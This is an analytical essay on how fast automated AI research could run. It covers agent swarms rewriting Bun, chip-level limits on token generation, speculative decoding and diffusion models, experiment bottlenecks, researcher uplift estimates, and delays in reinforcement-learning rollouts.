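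*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes a larger project. Sumner created Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript code, and wanted to move its 535,496 lines from the programming language Zig to Rust, which prevents many memory errors. He estimated that this would take a small team of engineers a full year, but it took 11 days with an early version of Claude Fable 5.

The work was divided by file. At the busiest stage, 64 agents translated Bun's 1,448 Zig files and wrote up to 1,300 lines per minute. Two other agents reviewed each change. They saw only the change, not the reasoning behind it, and were told to assume the change was wrong.

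Much of the project still had to happen in order. Sumner first spent three hours with Claude working out how to translate common patterns, and then agents analysed how every part of the program used memory. He tried the method on three files before starting on the rest. The first full run failed within minutes because agents sharing one copy of the code kept undoing one another's work, so he changed the instructions and divided the agents among four copies.

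According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, translating Bun into Rust took about two days, and none of the resulting code compiled. Fixing about 1,600 compiler errors, one section of the program at a time, took another 12 hours. The agents had to do this before they could get Bun's individual commands to run and work through its full set of tests. Even if the translation had been instant, the project would still have taken about nine days. More agents might have shortened some of the later stages, but they could not have tested the program before it compiled.

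Eleven days instead of a year is a speed-up of about 33 times, slightly more than the 30 in many forecasts. But the year is Sumner's estimate, and he works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025. The figure also compares dozens of agents with a small team, and Sumner spent most of the 11 days monitoring the agents and correcting their instructions. It is good evidence that a swarm can quickly finish a project that divides easily, but it provides little evidence about the speed of a single chain of reasoning.

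Both projects depended on unusually good tests. Carlini put most of his effort into the tests and the agents' working environment. He says the verifier must be "nearly perfect", or Claude will solve the wrong problem. Late in the project, new features often broke old ones until he made the agents run stricter checks before adding code. Bun already had tests with about a million checks. They were written in TypeScript, which Bun runs, so they worked on both the Zig and the Rust versions.

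### When a result is slow to check

Both teams also had a working program to copy. Carlini's agents could compare their compiler with GCC, and Sumner's could compare each new file with the old one. Chris Lattner, the creator of the Swift programming language, wrote in a review quoted by Simon Willison that Claude's compiler looked more like a competent textbook compiler than an experimental research one. A researcher looking for a better way to train models has no finished version to compare their work with.

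Some AI research has a fast and reliable check. When Anthropic asks a new model to speed up training code, for example, timing the code shows whether the model succeeded. Many parallel attempts should help a lot with such work. A new training method is harder to judge, because a gain on a small model may disappear on a large one, and two runs of the same experiment can give different results.

An unreliable test does more damage when good ideas are rare. Suppose that 1% of a model's ideas work, and that all the good ideas pass an experimental test but so do 5% of the bad ones. Among 10,000 ideas, 100 good ones and 495 bad ones pass, so an idea that passes has only a 17% chance of being good. Sampling ten times as many ideas doesn't change this percentage. For it to reach 90%, only about one bad idea in 900 could pass.

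The laboratory can instead repeat the experiment on the ideas that passed. If the errors are independent, a second test raises the share of good ideas to about 80% and a third to almost 99%. Running the tests one after another saves computing power, because most bad ideas drop out after the first, but each test adds another wait. Running all three on every idea at once removes the extra waits but uses nearly three times as much computing power.

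Now suppose that, in the earlier example of ten dependent steps, each idea takes 33 minutes to think of and a day to test by experiment. An agent that tests one idea at a time needs about 20 days on average. If it thinks of eight ideas at once for each step and the laboratory can test them all together, it has a 96% chance of finishing in just over ten days. If the laboratory has only enough chips for one experiment at a time, thinking of the ideas all at once saves only a few hours.

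## How fast can a single reasoning chain be made to run?

The leading AI models of late 2026 generate about 45 to 70 tokens per second at standard prices. Their developers charge more to run some of them at up to 2.5 times that speed, and specialized chips run some large models at 750 to 1,000 tokens per second. When a chain can't be split up, a laboratory can finish it sooner only by shortening it or by generating each token faster. Adding ordinary chips speeds up generation at first, but beyond a few dozen, more chips slow it down because they have to exchange data in every layer.

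### Where the time goes

Erdil's model counts the time that chips spend on three jobs for each token: reading the weights from memory, doing the arithmetic, and communicating with one another. A single chip has nobody to communicate with, and it can read and calculate at the same time, so only the slower of those two jobs matters:

**time per token = the larger of (weights in bytes ÷ memory bandwidth) and (2 × number of weights × batch size ÷ operations per second)**

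The 2 is there because each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition for every chain in the batch.

The weights of Llama 3 70B take up 140 gigabytes at two bytes each, and a chip must read them all to generate each token. Nvidia's H100 chip reads 3.3 terabytes per second, so this would take 42 milliseconds if the weights fit in its 80 gigabytes of memory. The arithmetic for one chain would take only 0.14 milliseconds per token. The chip could therefore serve about 300 chains at once before arithmetic took longer than reading the weights, but each chain would get only 24 tokens per second.

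Several chips can split the weights between them, so that each reads only its own part. But each matrix multiplication then produces partial results on different chips, and the chips have to add these up before the next multiplication can start. Erdil counts four consecutive multiplications per layer: one prepares the attention mechanism, one processes its output, and two belong to the "feedforward" part that follows. Llama 3 70B has 80 layers, so its chips have to exchange results 320 times per token.

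Each hop between two chips takes about a microsecond, which adds up to 320 microseconds for a single hop in every exchange. Most exchanges need more than one. Operators cut each matrix both lengthwise and crosswise, so with *n* chips about √*n* of them take part in each exchange, and the data has to go round that group twice. This gives

**time per token = 320 microseconds × 2(√n − 1) + 42 milliseconds ÷ n**

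| Chips | Communication | Reading weights | Total | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 ms | 42.4 ms | 42.4 ms | 24 |
| 4 | 0.6 ms | 10.6 ms | 11.2 ms | 89 |
| 16 | 1.9 ms | 2.7 ms | 4.6 ms | 219 |
| 26 | 2.6 ms | 1.6 ms | 4.3 ms | 234 |
| 64 | 4.5 ms | 0.7 ms | 5.1 ms | 194 |
| 256 | 9.6 ms | 0.2 ms | 9.8 ms | 102 |

Speed peaks at 234 tokens per second with 26 chips. Up to that point, each added chip saves more reading time than it adds in communication time. Beyond it, there is little reading time left to save, so the extra communication slows generation. The slowdown would be smaller than the last row shows, because an operator with that many chips would connect them in a tree rather than a ring, which reduces the communication delay but doesn't remove it.

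When chips communicate, the time is spent starting and delivering each message, so more bandwidth between them would not help much. According to Erdil, the amount of data sent becomes the main bottleneck only with batches of 500 or more chains per chip, which nobody would use for fast service.

His more detailed model includes fixed delays of about 4 microseconds to start each multiplication and 6.8 to start each exchange. Each token requires 320 of both, so the delays add up to 3.5 milliseconds per token, which would keep Llama 3 70B below 290 tokens per second no matter how many chips shared the work of reading the weights. With the weights compressed to one byte each, the model gives a maximum of 152 tokens per second on H100s, compared with 132 on A100s, the previous generation, and 105 on V100s, the generation before that. Two generations of hardware raised the top speed of a single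 chain by only 45%, though they cut the cost of running many chains far more.

### Larger models and faster memory

In the simpler model, the shortest possible time per token for a large model is roughly proportional to

**(layers × exchanges per layer × time per hop)^(2/3) × (weights in bytes ÷ memory bandwidth)^(1/3)**

The number of layers also tends to grow with model size, roughly as the fourth root of the number of weights. Substituting this into the formula makes the time per token grow as the square root of the number of weights, so a model with four times as many weights generates tokens half as fast.

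Erdil checked the rule against Google's PaLM models. The versions with 8, 62 and 540 billion weights took 4, 13 and 32 milliseconds per token at their fastest. Given the smallest model's time, the rule predicts 11 and 33 milliseconds for the other two. He warns against making too much of the match, because the formula leaves out several effects that happen to cancel.

The rule describes dense models, which use all their weights for every token. Many large models are now "mixture-of-experts" models, which use only some of their weights for each token. In Erdil's detailed model, the mixture-of-experts model DeepSeek-V3 can reach 215 tokens per second on H100s and the dense Llama 3.1 405B only 122, even though DeepSeek-V3 has more weights in total.

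Because of the cube root in the formula, doubling memory bandwidth makes each chain at most 26% faster. Groq's chips had about 24 times the H100's memory bandwidth in 2024, which by the formula would make a chain at most 2.9 times as fast. In measurements from that year, Groq served models two to three times as fast as the fastest provider using Nvidia chips. Each Groq chip has only about 230 megabytes of memory, so an operator would need about 600 of them to hold Llama 3 70B at two bytes per weight.

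### Buying speed with throughput

Steinhardt (2022), in *How fast can we perform a forward pass?*, argued that an operator willing to waste some computing power could gain far more speed. Suppose each chip holds one square block of a matrix. If the operator halves the height and width of the blocks and also halves the batch, each chip has a quarter as much data to read and send, and an eighth as much arithmetic. Each token then takes a quarter of the time, but the operator needs four times as many chips to serve half as many chains, so each chip produces half as many tokens per second.

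In general, cutting throughput by a factor of *k* makes each chain *k*² times faster. With *k* = 5 the gain is 25-fold, which explains the increase from 5 to 125 times human speed in Steinhardt's forecast for 2030.

The argument leaves out the fixed delay in each step, which Steinhardt acknowledges eventually limits the speed. Judging by his own figures, this seems to happen early. He estimates that a matrix multiplication on A100 chips takes 4 to 5 microseconds in practice, including about 1.5 microseconds of delay. If the other 3 microseconds shrank 25-fold and the delay stayed the same, the multiplication would take 1.6 microseconds, so paying five times as much per token would make it 2.8 times faster rather than 25.

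Erdil's model is even less favourable, because the communication delay grows as more chips join each exchange. Going from 26 chips to 104 would cut the reading time for Llama 3 70B to 0.4 milliseconds but raise the communication time to 5.9 milliseconds, so the rate would drop from 234 tokens per second to about 160.

Operators also start closer to the speed limit than Steinhardt's argument implies. For five models, Erdil compared the fastest possible set-up with one that balances speed against price roughly as the market does, and the fastest set-up was 1.6 to 2 times as fast. A forecaster who assumes that a rich laboratory could reach 25 times the standard token rate on the same chips is therefore probably overestimating the speed by a factor of ten or so.

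### Speculative decoding

In speculative decoding, a small, fast model proposes the next few tokens, and the large model then checks them all at once. This can save time because a model can process existing tokens faster than it can generate new ones.

Suppose the small model guesses five tokens. The large model computes its own probability for each one. If that probability is at least as high as the small model's, the software keeps the token. If it is only half as high, the software keeps the token half the time. At the first rejection, the software drops the remaining guesses and draws a replacement using probabilities that correct for the small model's bias. The finished text has exactly the same distribution as text from the large model alone, so quality doesn't suffer.

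Let *a* be the chance that a guess is accepted, *g* the number of guesses per round, and *T* and *t* the times that the large and small models need for one pass. Then, on average,

**time per token = (1 − a)(T + g × t) ÷ (1 − aᵍ)**

If the large model takes 10 milliseconds, the small one takes 1, and the software keeps 80% of the guesses, a round of five guesses lasts 15 milliseconds and yields 3.4 tokens on average. That is 4.5 milliseconds per token instead of 10, or 2.2 times as fast. Longer rounds soon stop helping, because the software discards every guess after a wrong one. At 80% acceptance, the speedup could not exceed five times even if the small model took no time.

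Erdil measured acceptance rates in the Llama family that were typically between 70% and 90%. At 80%, his model predicts that speculative decoding makes Llama 3 70B 66% faster at the same cost per token and doubles the speed of Llama 3.1 405B. The 405B model gains more because the small draft model is faster relative to it. He also found that the fastest commercial service for Llama 3 70B was faster than his model allowed without speculative decoding or a similar technique. Published token rates therefore probably include this gain already, so forecasters shouldn't apply it again.

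### Long chains write more slowly

To write each token, a model has to read the data it has stored about every earlier token. This takes negligible time for a short text, but for a long reasoning chain it can take longer than reading the weights. Mistral Large 2, which has 123 billion weights, stores about 360 kilobytes per token. At 100,000 tokens, each chain has 36 gigabytes of stored data, compared with 244 gigabytes for the weights.

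All the chains in a batch share one reading of the weights, but each has its own stored data. With more than seven such chains in the batch, the stored data becomes the larger part of the reading. The table works this out for chains of 100,000 tokens on a fixed group of chips, counting only the time for reading memory:

| Chains in the batch | Data read per pass | Speed of each chain | Cost per token |
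|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 1,396 GB | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 388 GB | 3.6 times | 2.2 times |
| 1 | 280 GB | 5 times | 6.4 times |

A laboratory can thus avoid most of the slowdown if it is willing to pay. Reducing the batch from 32 chains to 4 is worth the extra cost when speed matters. Going from 4 to 1, the minimum, nearly triples the cost per token again but increases speed by less than 40%.

Newer model designs store less data for each token in the chain. DeepSeek-V3 stores about 60 kilobytes per token, a sixth as much as Mistral Large 2, in exchange for more arithmetic. With such a model, a chain can grow much longer before reading the data stored for earlier tokens slows it down.

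### Standard rates and fast modes in late 2026

Developers of the leading models rarely publish their models' sizes, so outsiders cannot calculate token rates from a formula, and the best evidence comes from timing the models. *GPT-6 Astra*, a page of measurements by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests commercial models, put OpenAI's model at 45 to 49 tokens per second in November 2026, depending on the effort setting. Readings vary with the date. Artificial Analysis had measured 54 soon after the model's release in September, and the Korean version of its page, *GPT-6 Astra (Max) 지능, 성능 및 가격 분석*, gave 71.

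Across the five effort settings, Astra's token rate hardly changed, but its time per test task rose from 3.1 minutes at the lowest setting to 19.2 minutes at the highest, where it wrote five times as many tokens. Its score on the company's index of model ability rose from 43 to 57. At the "high" setting, it scored 55 in 8 minutes, less than half the time it took at the highest setting.

OpenAI has since replaced Astra with GPT-6.2 Astra. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that the new model used 22% fewer output tokens than the old one on an internal test of professional work, while scoring higher. At the same token rate, that would cut the time spent generating output by 22%.

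Anthropic's models run at similar speeds. Build Fast with AI's *Claude Opus 4.7 Fast Mode Guide* gives roughly 61 tokens per second for Opus 4.7, although a vendor's blog is not strong evidence.

Both companies also sell faster service. According to Anthropic's *Fast mode*, several Claude models, including Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, can run at up to 2.5 times their normal speed with no change in quality, because the model itself is the same. OpenAI's *Fast mode for API Customers* lists the same maximum speedup for GPT-5.6 Sol.

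Reiner Pope, who heads the chip company MatX, explained how such a trade works in a lecture summarised in *Token economics* (2026) and *Entries for July 14, 2026* (2026). He thinks batch size matters most, followed by speculative decoding. That fits the calculation for long chains above, where reducing the batch size made each chain a few times faster, but reducing it further added almost no speed.

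The price of speed has fallen quickly. In February 2026, Anthropic charged $150 per million output tokens for Opus 4.6 in fast mode, compared with $25 normally (Willison 2026, *Claude*). Customers paid six times as much for 2.5 times the speed. Anthropic cut the fast price to $50 for Opus 4.8 and $40 for Opus 5.5, which is 1.6 times the normal price of Opus 4.6. By Steinhardt's rule, running 2.5 times as fast also costs 1.6 times as much, though the match may be a coincidence. Anthropic's figures are prices rather than costs, and they depend on its profit margin and on how many chips it has to spare.

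Anthropic recommends standard speed for long autonomous tasks, since most customers don't mind waiting for them. A company trying to automate its own research would prioritize speed, and might choose a faster set-up than anyone currently sells. On Erdil's figures, though, it would soon reach a point where spending more on ordinary chips didn't increase speed any further.

### Linked racks and wafer-sized chips

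Nvidia addresses communication delay by linking more chips closely. H100s usually come in machines of eight, and messages between machines are much slower than messages within one. The newer NVL72 is a rack of 72 chips that work as a single machine. By Erdil's formula, an exchange among 24 chips takes about 17 microseconds if they sit in three separate machines and 11.5 if they share one. Communication time therefore falls by about a third if the links in the larger rack are as quick as those inside an H100 machine. The remaining time is mostly the fixed delay in starting an exchange, which a bigger rack doesn't change.

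Chip makers normally print many chips on a disc of silicon, called a wafer, and cut them apart, but Cerebras keeps almost the whole wafer as one chip. It puts the memory, a type called SRAM, on the wafer next to the circuits that do the arithmetic. SRAM is much faster than the memory that Nvidia stacks beside its chips, but it takes up far more space, so each of the newest wafers holds only 44 gigabytes. Cerebras (2026) gives the memory bandwidth as 43.2 petabytes per second, which is enough to read the entire memory in about one microsecond. An H100 takes 24 milliseconds to read its 80 gigabytes.

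The best independent measurement is of Kimi K2.6, an open model from Moonshot AI with a trillion weights. Artificial Analysis timed it at 981 tokens per second on Cerebras hardware, the highest rate it had recorded for a model of that size, according to *Cerebras запустила трильйонну AI-модель Kimi K2.6 із частотою 1000 токенів на секунду* in the trade magazine Компьютерное Обозрение. This was 6.7 times as fast as the quickest service using GPUs, the type of chip Nvidia makes, which implies that the GPU service ran at about 146 tokens per second. Cerebras stores the weights in the model's original four-bit format, so the speed does not seem to come from compressing the model further.

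These figures suggest that memory no longer limits the model's speed. A trillion weights at four bits each take up 500 gigabytes, which fills at least 12 wafers. Reading all 12 in turn would take about 24 microseconds on the older wafers used in the test, and passing data between them would take about 60 more. The total is less than a tenth of the millisecond that each token took. Most of the remaining time must go on arithmetic, moving data within each wafer, and overheads.

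Cerebras also runs GPT-5.6 Sol, one of OpenAI's large models. In *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast with OpenAI*, Er (2026) claims that it generates up to 750 tokens per second with no loss of quality, and that this is 11 times the speed of Claude Fable 5 and 5 times that of Opus 4.8 in fast mode. Those ratios imply about 68 and 150 tokens per second for the two Claude models, which fits the other evidence. Er works for Cerebras, and only selected customers had access at first. Sol is also somewhat less capable than the newer Astra, which scored six points higher on the main index of Artificial Analysis (2026).

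Cerebras claims that its next system, the CS-4, will run GPT-OSS-120B at more than 4,400 tokens per second, up to 30 times as fast as GPUs. The speed may be real, but the comparison is generous because it implies a GPU rate of only about 147 tokens per second. MEO Advisors' *Median output throughput (tokens/s)* (2026), which republishes measurements by Artificial Analysis, gives a median of 358 for the same model in June, though some of the services measured may use specialized chips rather than GPUs. GPT-OSS-120B is also small by current standards, with about an eighth as many weights as Kimi K2.6.

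Another company, Gimlet, splits the work between Cerebras wafers and GPUs, giving each the parts that suit it best. Lagonsin (2026), in *Gimlet & Cerebras to deliver AI inference at speed*, reports a target of up to 3,000 tokens per second, not a measured speed. The system already runs for private customers.

### Diffusion language models

Diffusion language models can correct many tokens in each pass, rather than needing a separate pass for each token. Inception's Mercury 2 is the best-known commercial example. According to AI := Driven (2026), Inception claims 1,009 tokens per second on ordinary Nvidia chips at $0.75 per million output tokens, while Artificial Analysis measured about 655. By June 2026, the measured speed in MEO Advisors' table had risen to 1,075 tokens per second, three times that of the next model listed.

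Mercury 2, a diffusion model, reaches speeds similar to those on Cerebras hardware without needing special hardware itself, and it costs less than a fiftieth as much as Astra. But it is less capable, and nobody has yet shown that a diffusion model can match the best conventional models on hard problems.

A diffusion model's tokens may also contribute less to a long argument than a conventional model's. A diffusion model that produces 1,000 tokens in 50 passes makes a twentieth as many sequential passes as a conventional model would. If the problem needs those steps, the theorem by Liu and colleagues suggests that some diffusion models can't make up for the missing ones just by adding more corrections. Token rates are therefore a poor way to compare the two kinds of model on serial problems.

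| Model and service | Weights | Tokens per second | Output price per million tokens | Quality | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, standard | Undisclosed | 45–71 | $50 | Among the best | Measured |
| Claude Opus 4.8, fast mode | Undisclosed | About 150 | $50 | Same as standard, says Anthropic | Implied by Er's comparison |
| Kimi K2.6, fastest GPU service | 1 trillion | About 146 | – | Strong open model | Implied by a measured ratio |
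| GPT-5.6 Sol, Ultrafast | Undisclosed | Up to 750 | – | Below Astra | Company claim |
| Kimi K2.6 on Cerebras | 1 trillion | 981 | – | Same four-bit weights as the original | Measured |
| Mercury 2 (diffusion) | – | 655–1,075 | $0.75 | Less capable | Measured |
| GPT-OSS-120B on the CS-4 | 120 billion | Over 4,400 | – | Much smaller model | Company claim |

Dean's forecast for *AI 2027* predicted that automated researchers would write 230 tokens per second in early 2027. Astra's standard service has reached between a fifth and a third of that speed, while GPT-5.6 Sol on Cerebras hardware already runs at three times the forecast speed. At Sol's speed, the 100,000-token chain in the running example takes a little over two minutes instead of 33.

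These measurements can't show how many copies a company could run at such speeds. Dean's forecast requires 300,000. According to the newsletter article *Cerebras*, OpenAI has ordered 750 megawatts of Cerebras computing power, to be delivered by 2028. An outsider can't convert this into a number of copies without knowing how many chains each wafer serves at full speed.

### Which gains add up?

Some improvements work on different parts of the delay, so their effects multiply. In Erdil's simple formula, halving either the time per hop or the number of exchanges makes a chain 1.6 times as fast. Either doubling memory bandwidth or halving the bytes per weight makes it 1.26 times as fast. All four changes together would make it four times as fast. Speculative decoding could roughly double the speed again, as long as the small model speeds up as well.

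Other improvements overlap. Fast modes and on-chip memory both reduce the time spent waiting for data, so a laboratory can't expect to multiply their respective speedups of 2.5 and 6.7 times. Once Cerebras has cut the reading time to a few microseconds, using a smaller batch saves little more time. Diffusion and speculative decoding overlap too, because both finalize several tokens in one pass of the large model.

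The remaining limits are far above current speeds. A signal in a cable crosses a two-metre rack in about 10 nanoseconds, so 320 exchanges would take about 3 microseconds if distance were the only delay, allowing about 300,000 tokens per second. The arithmetic sets a tighter limit. Brown-Cohen and colleagues counted 11,662 consecutive operations in one pass of a Gemma 3 model. At one nanosecond each, these would take 12 microseconds, allowing about 85,000 tokens per second. Current hardware is 20 to 2,000 times slower than this, depending on the model and the chips.

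*LLMs Can Be Faster Than You Think* lists ways to run models faster, including chips with one model's weights permanently built into the circuits, faster clocks with extreme cooling, and computing with light. Its author would not be surprised if a short programming task that takes 1.5 seconds on Cerebras hardware could eventually take 10 milliseconds. This is an informed guess, with no prototype to support it. Chips with fixed weights would also suit AI researchers badly if their models improved every few months, because each new model would need a new chip.

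Several items on the list also change the model rather than the hardware, for example by merging several layers into one wide layer. Google's PaLM did something similar on a small scale by running the attention and feedforward parts of each layer side by side. By Erdil's count, this can reduce the exchanges per layer from four to two. A model with fewer consecutive steps finishes each pass sooner, but it also does less serial work in that pass. This may not matter on an easy task, but on a problem that has to be solved in order, the model may need more tokens to make up for the missing layers and would then lose some of the time saved.

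## What else in AI research has to wait?

Once thinking is fast, AI research usually has to wait for experiments. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that making coding about 100 times faster would make algorithmic progress only about five times faster. Five AI researchers gave estimates from 1.5 to 20 times for the speedup from AI that does all of a company's thinking. Long reasoning chains also slow some experiments, because a laboratory training a reasoning model has to wait for the model to write its chains.

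### One research cycle

A researcher has an idea, writes code to test it, runs an experiment, analyses the result and picks the next idea. Kokotajlo and Lifland describe what a typical month of this might look like at a leading company. Most of the computing power goes to one big training run, and several teams share the rest. Each team does one small training run a week and debugs its code in even smaller runs in between. The teams then test the best ideas at larger scales, and a few end up in the big run.

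Suppose a team works 40 hours from Monday to Friday and leaves a 48-hour run going over the weekend. AI researchers who replaced the team could work day and night and start the next cycle as soon as the run ended. If they did the team's 40 hours of work 30 times faster, each cycle would take just over 49 hours, and they would complete 3.4 cycles a week. If they were only 1.8 times faster, as in the running example, they would complete 2.4 cycles a week. Reducing their thinking speed to about a seventeenth would therefore slow research by only 30%.

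The company may not have enough chips even for this. Kokotajlo and Lifland describe chips that are rarely idle, because one team's experiment runs while another team writes code. If every team started 3.4 runs a week instead of one, the company would need 3.4 times as many chips. With a fixed number of chips, it has to drop some projects, make the experiments smaller or learn more from each one.

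### How 100 times becomes five times

Even if people still have to wait for experiments, very fast coding lets a company get more out of its chips. Kokotajlo and Lifland base their guess of five times on these effects:

| Effect | Guessed speed-up | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Flexible prioritisation | 1.5 to 3 times | The most important project can use most of the chips for a while |
| Smaller experiments | 1.2 to 2 times | Teams look for cheaper tests and favour research that needs less computing power |
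| Less waste | 1.2 to 2 times | AI finds bugs before a run, watches it and stops it early |
| More elaborate experiments | 1.1 to 1.5 times | One run tests more variables or rules out more explanations |
| Lack of diversity | 0.8 to 1 times | Copies of one model share the same blind spots |

The first effect is the largest. If a company today gave its best team all the chips instead of 20% of them, the team might work only about 1.5 times faster, because the chips would be mostly idle while the team wrote code. If coding were almost instant, the team could start each experiment soon after the last one finished, and might work nearly five times faster.

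Multiplied together, the guesses give a speed-up of 5.8 times, with a 90% range of 3.4 to 10. Kokotajlo and Lifland settle on five, which they call "just a guess". For AI that does a researcher's whole job, the same method gives 417 times, which they think is too high. They instead use about 25, the result of two other methods. Multiplying separate guesses may therefore overstate the gain.

One of the other methods starts from thinking speed. A researcher who works 30 times faster has only a thirtieth as much computing power for each hour of work. Kokotajlo and Lifland asked six AI safety researchers how fast they would progress with a tenth of their computing power, and the median answer was 60% of their current pace. They lowered this to 40% for researchers at leading companies, whose work needs more computing power, and extrapolated to about 22% for a thirtieth of the computing power.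 Research would then go about seven times as fast (30 × 0.22). The estimate depends heavily on a poll of six people and two adjustments, but it accounts for limited computing power, which the 30-fold increase in thinking speed alone does not.

### What five AI researchers expected

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews from March 2024 with five current or former employees of leading AI companies. The interviewer asked them to imagine that 30 AI copies, equally skilled but 30 times faster, replaced each person at their company. In this scenario, the copies had their own computing power, and the computing power for experiments and training kept growing as it had in recent years.

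Each researcher first chose a project that had taken at least a month and estimated how long it would take in this scenario. The interviewer then asked how soon the company would make 3, 10 and 30 years' worth of progress, and how much improvements such as avoiding bugs or running smaller experiments would help.

| Researcher | Speed-up of a past project | Speed-up of AI progress overall | Gain from smaller experiments |
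|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 times | 1.5 to 3 times | 5% |
| 2 | 2 to 10 times | About 3.3 times | More than from avoiding all bugs |
| 3 | 8 to 11 times, possibly far more | 20 times | 10 times |
| 4 | 10 times | 10 times at first, about 3 times over a longer period | "Massively speeds things up" |
| 5 | No estimate | 3 to 10 times | 15% to 20% |

Most of them said the main limit was the time experiments take to run. One said that his company already had a backlog of experiments waiting for chips, so more thinking would not help enormously. Another said that AI could improve many things, including the choice of training data, but that each change would still need testing.

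They disagreed most about whether more thought would make experiments much better. One believed that good researchers already choose experiments well and that noisy results limit further improvement. Another believed that a few experiments are worth far more than the rest, and that the AI copies might find more of them.

The sample is only five researchers, whom Forethought found through its professional contacts. Forethought considers their views most representative of researchers who expect fairly rapid progress. Their answers were not always consistent. Kokotajlo and Lifland point out that the researchers' direct estimates average about five times, while multiplying their estimates for the separate improvements gives about 14. The interviews also took place six months before OpenAI released o1-preview, and the scenario assumed the speed of 30 times. The interviews are therefore evidence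 about how much experiments would hold back fast researchers, not about whether AI researchers would be fast.

### Eight times as much code at Anthropic

By 2026, one company had published figures on a real increase in coding. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of that year its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as they had between 2021 and 2024. In a note from July 2026, Thomas Kwa, who works at METR, estimated how much more research this allowed each person to do. He calls this the researcher's uplift, *U*. If *M* is the increase in code and β is the share of working time that researchers spent on coding before they had AI, then

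**U = M^β**

The formula comes from a standard economic model in which research output equals code raised to the power β, multiplied by all other work raised to the power 1 − β. Kwa assumes that researchers spent half their time coding, which makes β one half, and that AI does not help with anything else. With eight times as much code, the uplift is the square root of 8, or 2.83. This means that eight times the code with the same amount of other work produces as much research as 2.83 times as much of both.

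A stricter model would assume that research always needs code and other work in the same proportions. Even if coding took no time, researchers could only double their other work, so they could use only twice as much code. An eightfold increase in code fits this model only if much of the extra code is worth little. Kwa also tried models between and beyond these two, varying how easily code can replace other work. The uplift stayed between 2.75 and 2.91 over the range he considers plausible.

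The quality of the code matters more than the choice of model. If AI mainly speeds up code that matters less, the uplift falls to between 2.3 and 2.7. AI may also use more lines to do the same thing. In an earlier METR trial, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines per task when they could use AI. Adjusting for this with a middle value of 1.83 reduces an eightfold increase in code to a 4.4-fold increase, and the uplift drops to about two. Researchers may also write code they hardly need because writing it has become easy or because they enjoy it. Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5. He says some of his METR colleagues disagree, and that Claude checked the mathematics but no second person did.

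The company's overall progress speeds up less than its researchers do, because progress also needs computing power. Kwa uses a rough formula from Ryan Greenblatt that raises the gain in labour to the power 0.55. A 2.83-fold gain in labour then makes progress 1.77 times as fast, which fits Anthropic's statement in April 2026 that AI was "well short of" doubling its pace of progress. Under the same two formulas, a 100-fold rise in coding output would give an uplift of 10 and make progress about 3.5 times as fast, not far from Kokotajlo and Lifland's guess of five.

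A researcher's uplift also doesn't show how long any one project takes. Someone could get 2.8 times as much done by running several projects at once, even if each took as long as before.

### Waiting for the longest chain

Some experiments are slow because the model being trained has to reason at length. In reinforcement learning, the model makes many attempts, called rollouts, at a batch of problems. A program scores the rollouts, and the trainer adjusts the model's weights to make the successful ones more likely. The updated model then attempts the next batch. In the standard, synchronous method, the trainer waits for every rollout in the batch to finish before it updates the weights.

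A rollout of 100,000 tokens takes 2,000 seconds at 50 tokens per second. If every batch contains one this long, 1,000 successive updates take 2 million seconds, or 23 days, not counting the time for scoring and the updates themselves. More chips would let the laboratory use bigger batches, but the batches would still have to run one after another. At 1,000 tokens per second, the same rollouts would take 28 hours.

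The other work in each step adds to the 23 days. In *DORA*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2026) at the Chinese company Meituan put the rollouts' share of each step at 50% to 80%, which would stretch the total to between 29 and 46 days. They add that a laboratory can't easily leave out the longest rollouts, which can be more than ten times the typical length, because these often contain the most involved reasoning and the model has the most to learn from them.

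*TAILROLL* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026) measured how closely the duration of a step matches that of its longest response. In one test, the typical response took 5 seconds, but one step had to wait 94 seconds for its slowest. Across the set-ups tested, the median step took only 0.3% to 1.4% longer than the theoretical minimum, which was always the time of the longest response, so even a scheduler that knew every response's length in advance would have saved almost no time. The systems generating the responses were idle 17% to 57% of the time.

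These delays are common even when very long responses are rare. *Accelerating Long-Tail Generation in Synchronous RLHF Training via Adaptive Tensor Parallelism* (2026) found that a batch of 128 responses contained 2.8 extremely long ones on average. It speeds up the end of each step by changing how chips share the model. *Seer* (2025) found that the last few responses can take up nearly half of the rollout time, and it recommends speculative decoding. Both methods speed up the longest chain without changing what the model learns, but that chain still faces the same hardware limits as any other.

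A laboratory can also stop the longest responses early. A common training method, GRPO, has the model answer each question several times and compares the answers' scores. Gholipour and colleagues stop a slow response once enough of the others have finished, and don't train on the unfinished text. They also move responses from busy chips to idle ones. Together, the two changes cut the time per step by 21% to 22%, with similar training rewards over 300 steps. But a model may need its longest attempts to solve the hardest problems, and it can't learn from attempts that are cut off.

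### Training on stale data

Asynchronous training avoids the wait by letting the trainer continue with whatever rollouts have finished. By the time a long rollout arrives, the trainer has updated the model, so the data is "stale", meaning it shows what an older version of the model would do.

Li, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?*, found that asynchronous training was faster, but that the models did worse because they learned from stale data. In a timing test with six chips, a training step took 97 seconds with the synchronous method and 26 with the asynchronous one. After up to 300 steps, the small model Qwen3-8B averaged 41.1% on six maths tests with synchronous training and 36.3% with asynchronous training. Another small model, which could run code while it reasoned, scored 45.1% and 29.2% respectively.

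They recovered the loss by discarding some of the stalest rollouts. Rollouts become stale while the model writes them, and more so while they wait for the trainer. The new method, PACE, discards rollouts when too many are waiting, but is more lenient with long ones if the model has changed little since it began them. Without this allowance, it would mostly remove hard problems. PACE scored 41.3% on the maths tests and 47.9% on code, and took 28 seconds per step. It matched the synchronous result on the maths tests with 47% less chip time, so the saving was closer to a factor of two than the 3.4 its step times suggest.

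Much longer chains would be harder to handle this way. Li, Ling and colleagues limited responses in these tests to 8,192 tokens, and learning was already noticeably slower at first when they allowed data up to eight updates old. If the trainer made an update every 26 seconds, a chain that took 2,000 seconds would be about 76 updates old when it finished. If data could be at most eight updates old, the trainer could make only eight updates in those 2,000 seconds, so 1,000 updates would take at least 2.9 days. That is far less than 23 days, but the minimum still depends on the length of the chain.

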